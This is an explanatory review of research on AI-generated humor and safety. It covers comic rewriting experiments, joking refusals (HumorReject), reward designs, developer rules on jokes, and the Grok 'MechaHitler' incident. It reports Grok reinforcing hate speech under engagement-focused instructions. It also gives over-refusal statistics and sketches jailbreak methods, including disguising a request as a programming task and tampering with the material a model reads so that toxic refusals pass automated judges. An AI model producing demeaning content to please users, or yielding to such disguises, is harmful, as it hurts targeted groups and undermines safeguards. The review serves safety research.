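Comedians often ask AI models to improve their material, so Cui and colleagues studied how models turn plain text into comedy. They removed the humor from comic texts they considered risky, which gave them a plain and a comic version of each. They then showed a model one pair as an example and asked it to make another plain text funny in the same way.

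In one variation, the models had to rewrite the example's plain text themselves. For comparison, they also continued comic texts without seeing such an example. GPT-5.1 judged the results, and human experts then reviewed them. The table shows averages for five models, calculated from the separate results.

| Task | Toxic | Stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a comic text, with no harmful example | 6.5% | 4.9% |
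| Rewrite a new plain text after a harmful example | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Rewrite the plain text from the example | 14.3% | 8.5% |

Models that had seen a harmful example wrote more toxic text even when the material was new. The increase ranged from less than one percentage point for Kimi-K2.6 to about seven for GPT-OSS and Qwen3.6-Flash. Stereotypes in new material barely changed on average.

The highest figures come from the least informative task, in which a model rewrites the plain text from the example. The prompt already contains the comic version, so the model can copy it. Cui and colleagues report that severe toxicity was about seven times as common in this task as in the comparison, up from about one text in 375 to about eight in 375.

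Cui and colleagues conclude that turning text into comedy introduces risks, but their experiment mainly shows that models imitate bad examples. No group of models was given a harmless comic rewrite, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being funny from the effect of the harmful example. The comparison task also involved continuing a joke instead of rewriting plain text, which may have affected the results.

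Researchers could give one group harmful comic examples, another harmless comic examples, and a third harmful examples with no humor. If comedy itself makes the output more toxic, even the harmless comic examples should raise toxicity above the level of ordinary rewriting. If imitation is the cause, both kinds of harmful example should raise it.

The finding still matters in practice because a comedian who gives a model an old routine as a style guide may get jokes that repeat the routine's prejudices as well as its rhythm.

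### Humorous posts by AI agents

Cui and colleagues also looked for harmful humor outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on their own). In more than 30,000 entries from the site, humorous content was more likely than other content to be unsafe. This is a correlation, and it may have little to do with humor.

Part of the difference that Cui and colleagues found follows from how the safety labels are defined. The labels come from *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used five levels from "safe" to "malicious". The second level, "edgy", covers irony, exaggeration and mild provocation "without harm". Irony and exaggeration are common in humor, so humorous posts are bound to be labeled edgy more often. Cui and colleagues found the clearest difference among edgy and manipulative posts. Edgy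 posts are harmless by definition, while the definition of manipulative posts does not overlap with humor in this way.

The subject of a post may also explain some of the correlation. Jiang and colleagues rated 93% of posts about technology as safe, but only 40% of posts about politics. Suppose there are 1,000 posts on each subject, 10% of the technology posts and 40% of the political ones are humorous, and humor makes no difference to safety within either subject.

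| Type of post | Technology | Politics | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 7 unsafe of 100 | 240 unsafe of 400 | 49% |
| Not humorous | 63 unsafe of 900 | 360 unsafe of 600 | 28% |

In this example, humorous posts would look far more dangerous even though humor had no effect. The shares of humorous posts are invented, but the example shows why researchers need to compare posts on the same subject. Cui and colleagues report that over half of the unsafe posts about politics were humorous, but this would suggest a link between humor and unsafe content only if a smaller share of the safe political posts were humorous.

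A few prolific agents could also distort the results. Jiang and colleagues found that one agent had written 4,535 nearly identical posts, about a tenth of their collection. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Form Without Function*, 2026) found that ten agents had produced 20.5% of the harmful content in a larger collection. If a few such agents were both jokey and hostile, they could create a correlation that wouldn't hold for other agents.

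The posts also don't necessarily show what models write without instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues distinguish between harmful content that results from an agent's instructions and harmful content that the model produces by itself. An agent whose owner told it to play an offensive comedian would add to the correlation, but the owner would have asked for the offense.

### Pictures made funnier

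An experiment with images gives better evidence that a harmless request for humor can introduce stereotypes. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) noticed that when they asked ChatGPT to make a picture funnier, it often changed the people in it. For example, a White man driving a car became an obese man in oversized glasses.

PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* describes an experiment with AI-generated images. Two assistants who did not know the hypothesis each generated images from 150 descriptions of everyday activities, then asked for a funnier version of each, for a total of 600 images. The researchers recorded the apparent race, gender, age, body weight and visual impairment of the people shown.

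The funnier images contained more stereotypical portrayals of people who were old, heavy or visually impaired, but fewer racial minorities and women. Saumure and colleagues had expected more racial and gender stereotypes. They suggest that developers have worked hardest to prevent bias against the groups that attract the most political attention and have neglected others. The changes seemed to come mostly from DALL-E, which drew the images, and less from the descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for it.

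This design isolates the request for humor better than the Moltbook study does, because each funny image has an original for comparison. But the originals were already unrepresentative, since only 9.8% showed women and none showed people with high body weight. The share of heavy people therefore could not fall. The study also compared the originals only with funnier versions. Asking for a stranger or more dramatic picture might have produced the same exaggerated bodies and glasses.

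The results also show why counting minorities is a poor way to measure harm. A funnier picture with fewer women may contain fewer sexist jokes, but leaving women out can also be harmful.

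## How to train a model to be funny and keep its norms

Developers want models that can write good jokes without giving up their limits. One version of this aim is for a model to judge the substance of a request the same way whatever its tone, then answer in any tone that suits the user. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for model behavior, a user asks how to mail someone anthrax and wants the answer in iambic pentameter. The recommended response declines in verse. OpenAI marks a flat "I can't help with that" as a mistake, because the model could have refused in the requested form.

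For a demeaning joke, the substance includes whom the joke attacks and whether that person agreed to it.

### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI distinguishes root rules, which nobody can override, from defaults that users can change. The ban on hateful content about racial, religious and other protected groups is a root rule, while the rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is a default. The table paraphrases some of OpenAI's examples.

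| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| A short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast | Joke about his height, his hair and his subject |
| A user wants new taunts for a schoolmate who is gay | Decline, and offer ways to get laughs without putting anyone down |
| A user wants a list of hilarious racist jokes | Decline briefly, and offer sharp jokes that don't punch down |
| A user wants rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line | Write them |
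| A user complains that a coworker types slowly | Sympathize without mocking the coworker |

For the racist jokes, OpenAI also gives an example of a bad refusal, in which the model lectures the user about kindness. The model should refuse without preaching.

The professor gets his roast partly because height and baldness are not protected characteristics. A disabled comedian who wants jokes about their own disability might get less help. Users can lift the rule against abuse only where doing so doesn't conflict with the rule on hateful content, which bans insults and demeaning language about disability.

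Satire is another hard case. OpenAI lets the model depict hateful content "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts. That rule fits a history lesson better than *All in the Family*, where Archie Bunker's lines work because the actor delivers them as if he meant them. A model could reasonably count satire as a critical context, but it would have to read "objective" loosely.

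The model may translate, paraphrase or correct text that users supply themselves, even if the result would otherwise break the rules, as long as it adds no new forbidden material. This exception matters to comedians who want help with a script. The model could apparently fix the grammar of an offensive routine but not make the insults sharper.

OpenAI wants humor to fit the context when nobody has asked for a joke. If a user dreads Monday, the model should offer a little sympathy and perhaps suggest a good coffee. OpenAI marks a reply full of quips about bribing oneself with lattes as not subtle enough.

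OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates to these rules, in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities. The notes list no change to the rules on humor, but both updates included minor edits that OpenAI does not itemize.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment than on rules for particular cases. Anthropic sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and otherwise wants Claude to weigh competing values. For example, if someone asks for a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone could use the information to do harm. Some of Anthropic's specialized models don't fully fit the constitution and might follow different rules.

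OpenAI's worked examples make it easier for an outsider to check whether a model broke a rule. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for cases that nobody listed, such as the disabled comedian, but two careful readers could expect different answers from Claude in the same case.

### Pairs with the same substance

Written rules don't change a model until developers train it to follow them. Paired examples could teach it not to treat comic wording as a sign that a request is harmless. A developer could make them in four steps:

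1. Write a set of harmful and harmless requests in plain words.
2. Write a comic version of each, and have people check that a full answer would still give the user the same thing.
3. Decide once for each pair whether the model should help, then write responses in both a plain and a light tone.
4. Train the model on most of the pairs and keep the rest for testing.

The harmless pairs are essential because without them the model could learn that comedy is dangerous and refuse comedians more often. The training set also needs comic requests that resemble each other but differ in substance, so that the model can't tell them apart by tone. For example, one request could be for a sketch in which a burglar gets stuck in a cat flap, and another for a sketch in which he explains a break-in method that would really work.

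The developer could also penalize any difference in refusals within a pair. If $r(c, f)$ is the probability that the model refuses content $c$ in frame $f$, the quantity to minimize would be

$$L = L_{\text{response}} + \mu\,\big[r(c, \text{plain}) - r(c, \text{comic})\big]^2$$

Here $L_{\text{response}}$ measures how far the model is from the recommended responses, and $\mu$ sets the weight given to the squared difference in refusal rates. If the model refuses the plain version 90% of the time and the comic version 75% of the time, the squared difference is 0.0225. The difference is zero if the model refuses both versions 90% of the time, but also if the model never refuses either. The penalty therefore makes the model consistent without teaching it which requests to refuse.

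The best evidence for this method is Xiao and colleagues' experiment with 50 safety examples in poem style, though training with comic pairs would probably require more examples, and more varied ones.

Pairing a joke with a plain version is harder when the joke is demeaning, because the plain version may not have quite the same content. Developers could instead keep the comic form and change who the target is or whether they consented. The training examples could include a roast of the user, a roast of a friend who has asked for one, and a roast of a classmate who hasn't, so that the model has to learn that consent makes the difference.

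### Filtering the jokes

Developers can also control which jokes a model learns from. Joke collections from the internet contain many that are demeaning. For *CleanComedy* (2024), Vikhorev and colleagues filtered English and Russian jokes for toxicity and trained models on the rest.

A filter can remove only the demeaning jokes its detector catches, and detectors find open insults more easily than implied ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 jokes, 200 of them demeaning, and the filter works as follows.

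| Type of joke | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly demeaning | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Demeaning only to someone who gets the joke | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Harmless | 800 | 100 | 700 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the share of demeaning jokes falls from 20% to about 10%, but the share of those that are implied rises from half to seven eighths. A model trained on this collection might write fewer insults, but the ones it writes might be harder to spot.

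The 100 harmless jokes the filter removed would also be concentrated on certain subjects. Detectors often react to the name of a group or to subjects such as death, so the filter might remove a gay comedian's jokes about his own life and keep jokes about airline food. A model trained on the remaining jokes would be worse at some of the comedy people most want to write.

Filtering also usually comes after a language model has already been trained on many jokes. Clean examples can change which jokes it tends to write, but they don't erase what it learned from the earlier ones, and they don't include cruel jokes with explanations of what is wrong with them.

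### Rewarding funniness and penalizing harm

In reinforcement learning, developers can score each joke for both qualities. Because harmful jokes tend to score slightly higher for funniness, Dogra and colleagues call for objectives that explicitly trade off humor and safety. The simplest one subtracts a joke's harm $H$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from its funniness $F$:

$$R = F - \lambda H$$

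Suppose a model has written three jokes, and raters have scored their funniness and harm from 0 to 10.

| Joke | Funniness | Harm | Reward with weight 0 | Reward with weight 1 | Reward with weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Mild | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Clean | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The harsh joke wins when the weight is below 0.5, the mild joke when it is between 0.5 and 2, and the clean joke when it is above 2. A developer who wants the mild joke therefore has a fairly wide range to choose from.

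With a weighted reward, enough funniness can offset any amount of harm. With a weight of 1, a fourth joke with a funniness of 10 and a harm of 3 would score 7 and beat the mild joke, despite being as harmful as the harsh one. The formula also always selects the joke with the best score, even if every joke is vicious and the right choice might be to use none of them.

A fixed limit avoids both problems. The developer rejects every joke whose harm is above the limit and takes the funniest of the rest. With a limit of 1, the developer takes the mild joke, however funny the harsher ones are. If no joke passes, the model has to try again or decline. But differences in harm among the jokes that pass don't affect the choice. With a limit of 3, the developer would take the harsh joke, although the mild one is almost as funny and a third as harmful.

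Developers can combine a limit on serious harm with a weight on lesser harm. The reward that Yuan and colleagues described for safe completions, helpfulness multiplied by safety, works somewhat like this. If funniness replaces helpfulness and both scores run from 0 to 1, the harsh joke gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the mild joke 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the clean joke 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. A joke with a safety score of 0 would get a reward of 0, however funny it was.

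All these formulas depend on accurate harm scores. Suppose a joke mentions a disability without demeaning anyone and should score 7 for funniness and 0 for harm, but the detector reacts to the subject and gives it a 2 for harm. With a weight of 3, its reward falls from 7 to 1, and the clean joke earns more. The opposite mistake is worse in training. If the detector misses implied insults, the model may learn to make them, because it repeats whatever earns a reward.

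A developer would therefore need people to rate some of the jokes throughout training, especially those the detector scores as both very funny and completely harmless.

### Refusing with a joke

A model can also refuse a request by telling a harmless joke instead of giving the standard refusal sentence. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two open models to do this in *HumorReject*, which the AAAI artificial intelligence conference published in March 2026.

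Wu and colleagues chose jokes because they wanted a refusal that didn't depend on how the response began. Earlier research suggested that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. A model learns to begin with "I'm sorry", and if something makes it begin differently, it may go on to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A joke can follow almost any opening, even one that sounds like agreement.

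They built a set of 400 examples, each with a response for the model to prefer and one for it to avoid.

| Request | Response to prefer | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful requests | A joke by GPT-4o | A harmful answer by an open Mistral model |
| 200 harmless requests | An ordinary answer by the Mistral model | A joke by GPT-4o |

GPT-4o was instructed to answer harmful requests with jokes that were funny but didn't openly refuse or sound negative. When one request asked for a podcast episode with false information about a deadly disease, GPT-4o proposed an episode on "Spontaneous Chicken Dance Syndrome", which strikes people who hear the word "broccoli". Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the jokes for harm, and the researchers replaced any that failed.

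Wu and colleagues then trained the models with ORPO, a method that rewards the preferred response and penalizes the other at the same time. Let $p$ be how probable the model finds a response, averaged over its tokens, and let $o = p/(1-p)$ be the corresponding odds. For a preferred response $w$ and a response to avoid $l$, the quantity to minimize is

$$L = L_w - \lambda \log \frac{o_w}{o_w + o_l}$$

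The term $L_w$ is the ordinary training loss on the preferred response, and $\lambda$ weights the comparison. Suppose a model at first gives the joke a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5. The odds are 0.25 and 1, the fraction is 0.2, and its negative logarithm is 1.61. If training reverses the two probabilities, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the negative logarithm falls to 0.22. For a harmless request, the same formula trains the model to favor the ordinary answer over the joke.

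The researchers tested one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on 100 harmful requests before and after this training.

| Measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Humorous responses | 0% | 95% |
| Standard refusals | 96% | 2% |
| Responses judged safe | 97% | 100% |

The original model was already safe on these requests, so the training mostly changed how it refused. Wu and colleagues also trained a version on the same requests with a standard apology in place of each joke. The joke training mattered more in tests designed to keep the model from opening with a refusal. In the hardest of these tests, about 95% of the joking model's responses were safe, compared with 3% or 4% of the apologizing model's.

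The training did little damage to the models' ordinary work. Llama complied with 95.2% of 250 harmless requests that only sound dangerous before the training and 94.8% after it, while the Mistral model went from 97.2% to 94.0%. Two of the three rival defenses made the models refuse far more of these requests, and in one case the Mistral model complied with only 25.6%. The models trained to joke also answered general knowledge questions about as well as before, even directly after a harmful request.

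Some features of the study may have made the method look better than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened the training jokes and then judged the trained models' safety, so it could have missed the same kinds of harm both times. Half of the 100 test requests came from the same collection as the harmful training requests. GPT-4o and Claude also disagreed about whether 9 of 200 responses were safe. Six people reviewed those nine and sided with Claude in 34 of 54 judgments.

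The method also fails sometimes. When the researchers disguised a request as a programming task, a trained model gave advice on persuading parents to feed babies honey, which can cause fatal botulism.

The larger limitation is that this training doesn't make a model funny when users want it to be. In every harmless example, the joke was the response to avoid, so a model could learn to joke only when a request is harmful. Wu and colleagues tested knowledge questions and requests that sound dangerous, but not requests for comedy, so their results don't show whether the trained models became worse at writing jokes.

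### Fewer refusals and safer answers

Cui and colleagues tested humorous refusal on six newer models with 300 harmful requests. GPT-5.1 and human experts again judged the responses.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.7% | 9.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 46.7% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
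| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.4% | 31.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 76.0% | 4.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 91.7% | 82.3% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 86.7% | 29.9% | 91.8% | 96.9% |

The average refusal rate fell by 57 percentage points, while the share of safe responses rose by 5 points. A falling refusal rate therefore doesn't always mean a model has become more dangerous. If all the refusals were safe, about 67% of responses after the change were both safe and not refusals.

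Most of the gain in safety came from DeepSeek and Doubao, which had the most room to improve. GPT-5-mini became slightly less safe, giving about 10 unsafe responses instead of 5.

Cui and colleagues don't explain how they applied a training method to closed models such as GPT-5.6-Luna. They may have instructed the models to refuse humorously instead of training them, which could explain why GPT-5.6-Luna still refused 82% of the requests in the usual way. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refusals and safety can vary independently than that Wu and colleagues' training works on newer models.

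### When a joke is the wrong answer

A joke that gives no dangerous help can still demean someone. In the six-model test, the number of responses with stereotypes rose from 16 to 28, out of about 1,750 each time, though this increase could be due to chance (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.07). Toxic responses became slightly less common. The usual safety score would not have shown even a large increase in stereotypes. Wu and colleagues defined a safe response as one that gives no substantial help with the harmful request and doesn't endorse it, and an ethnic joke could meet that definition.

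Automated judges can also disagree about a joke that targets nobody. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks how to smuggle a bomb through an airport, and the model replies with a routine about a rubber chicken and "gag-themed terrorism". The response got a toxicity score of 3, apparently the highest on the scale, yet GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both rated it safe. The score and the ratings measure different things, since the routine is useless to a bomber but might upset someone who has lived through an attack. According to GPT-5.5, an open refusal and some safer help would have been better.

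A more serious objection is that a joke can trivialize the request. Someone who asks about poisons may be suicidal, and someone who asks how to hurt a relative may be living with abuse. If the model joked, they would feel that it hadn't taken them seriously, and they would get no help. Wu and colleagues say they chose jokes that avoid trivializing serious concerns, and they call for more work on cultural differences. But they trained their models to joke about harmful requests in general, and didn't test whether a joke suited the user's situation.

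A user may also not realize that a joke is a refusal, as when a teacher asks an innocent question about explosives and gets a story about dancing squirrels. OpenAI prefers a response that briefly explains what the model can't do and then helps as far as it safely can. For most harmful requests this seems better than a joke, because it is clear and may be useful. A joking refusal makes more sense when the user is plainly playing around, and the model can also combine the two approaches, as in the verse about anthrax.

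Someone who can tamper with the material a model reads can also make its joking refusals more toxic while automated judges still rate almost all of them as safe. Cui and colleagues tried to counter this in three models by labelling example texts as safe or unsafe. The labels reduced toxic and stereotypical content slightly, but the models refused more often and became much less funny.

The training examples may explain the loss of humor. Each paired a plain text with a harmful comic version, and the researchers apparently labeled the plain text safe and the comic one unsafe. A model could easily learn from this to treat humor itself as unsafe. Adding harmless jokes labeled as safe would test this explanation and might preserve more humor.

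### Grok's instructions

Developers can also make a model funny by instructing it to be, without further training. Wu and colleagues write that early versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, got their humor this way, according to leaked instructions. The researchers also told several other models to refuse harmful requests humorously. Some small models often failed to do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Qwen model followed the instructions better, but the effect lasted only while the instructions were in place.

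In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized on July 12 and blamed an update to the system around Grok rather than the underlying language model. The update, which was active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions. xAI said it had tested them and found three that were mainly responsible. Grok was supposed to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of a post in its reply, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

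According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values in some cases, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. A reply that faithfully reflects the tone of a thread full of jokes about Jews will probably be another joke about Jews. So an instruction that sounds like style advice, as most of these do, also determines what the reply says unless something else constrains its content.

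The incident is weaker evidence about humor than it may seem. The old instructions also allowed Grok to make jokes when appropriate, and xAI did not name that line as a cause. xAI was investigating its own product and published no results from its tests, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed. xAI also separated the instructions from the model too sharply, since a model with more firmly trained norms might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler.

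Other developers also set personality through instructions. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. Users can also choose a style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth. OpenAI's root rules are supposed to apply whatever the personality. A developer could check this by running the same harmful and harmless requests, in plain and comic form, with every personality. Each new personality would need this test before release, because even a small change in wording can have unintended effects.

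### Training character and safety together

If a model learns its humor from one set of instructions and its limits from separate training, the two can conflict. Developers could instead teach both as parts of one character.

In 2026, Anthropic described experiments with synthetic document fine-tuning, a method that might suit training a model to be funny and keep its norms. Researchers have language models write many documents, including fictional stories, imitations of ordinary training texts and discussions of who Claude is. They train a base model on these documents before it has learned to chat. Then they train it on a small set of conversations about many topics, to teach it the chat format rather than any particular behavior.

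For comedy, the documents could show one character in many situations. The character might roast a friend who has asked for it, write a sketch that mocks a corrupt mayor, refuse, without lecturing, to joke about a classmate's disability, and stop joking when someone is in distress. A model might learn from these examples when a joke is welcome as well as how to write one.

This could go wrong if the model learned the wit better than the restraint. Fiction is full of charming characters who are funny because they ignore the rules, and a model trained on many of them may copy their disregard for rules along with their wit. The stories would also contain the prejudices of the models that wrote them, including a tendency to use stereotypes as punch lines.

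To test whether teaching humor and safety together helps, researchers could train one model on documents about humor, another on documents about safety, and a third on documents that combine them, using the same amount of text for each. They would then give all three models the same harmful and harmless requests, in plain and comic form, and have people rate the jokes for funniness and harm. If the combined documents work better, the third model should refuse harmful requests as reliably as the safety model and be about as funny as the humor model on harmless ones.
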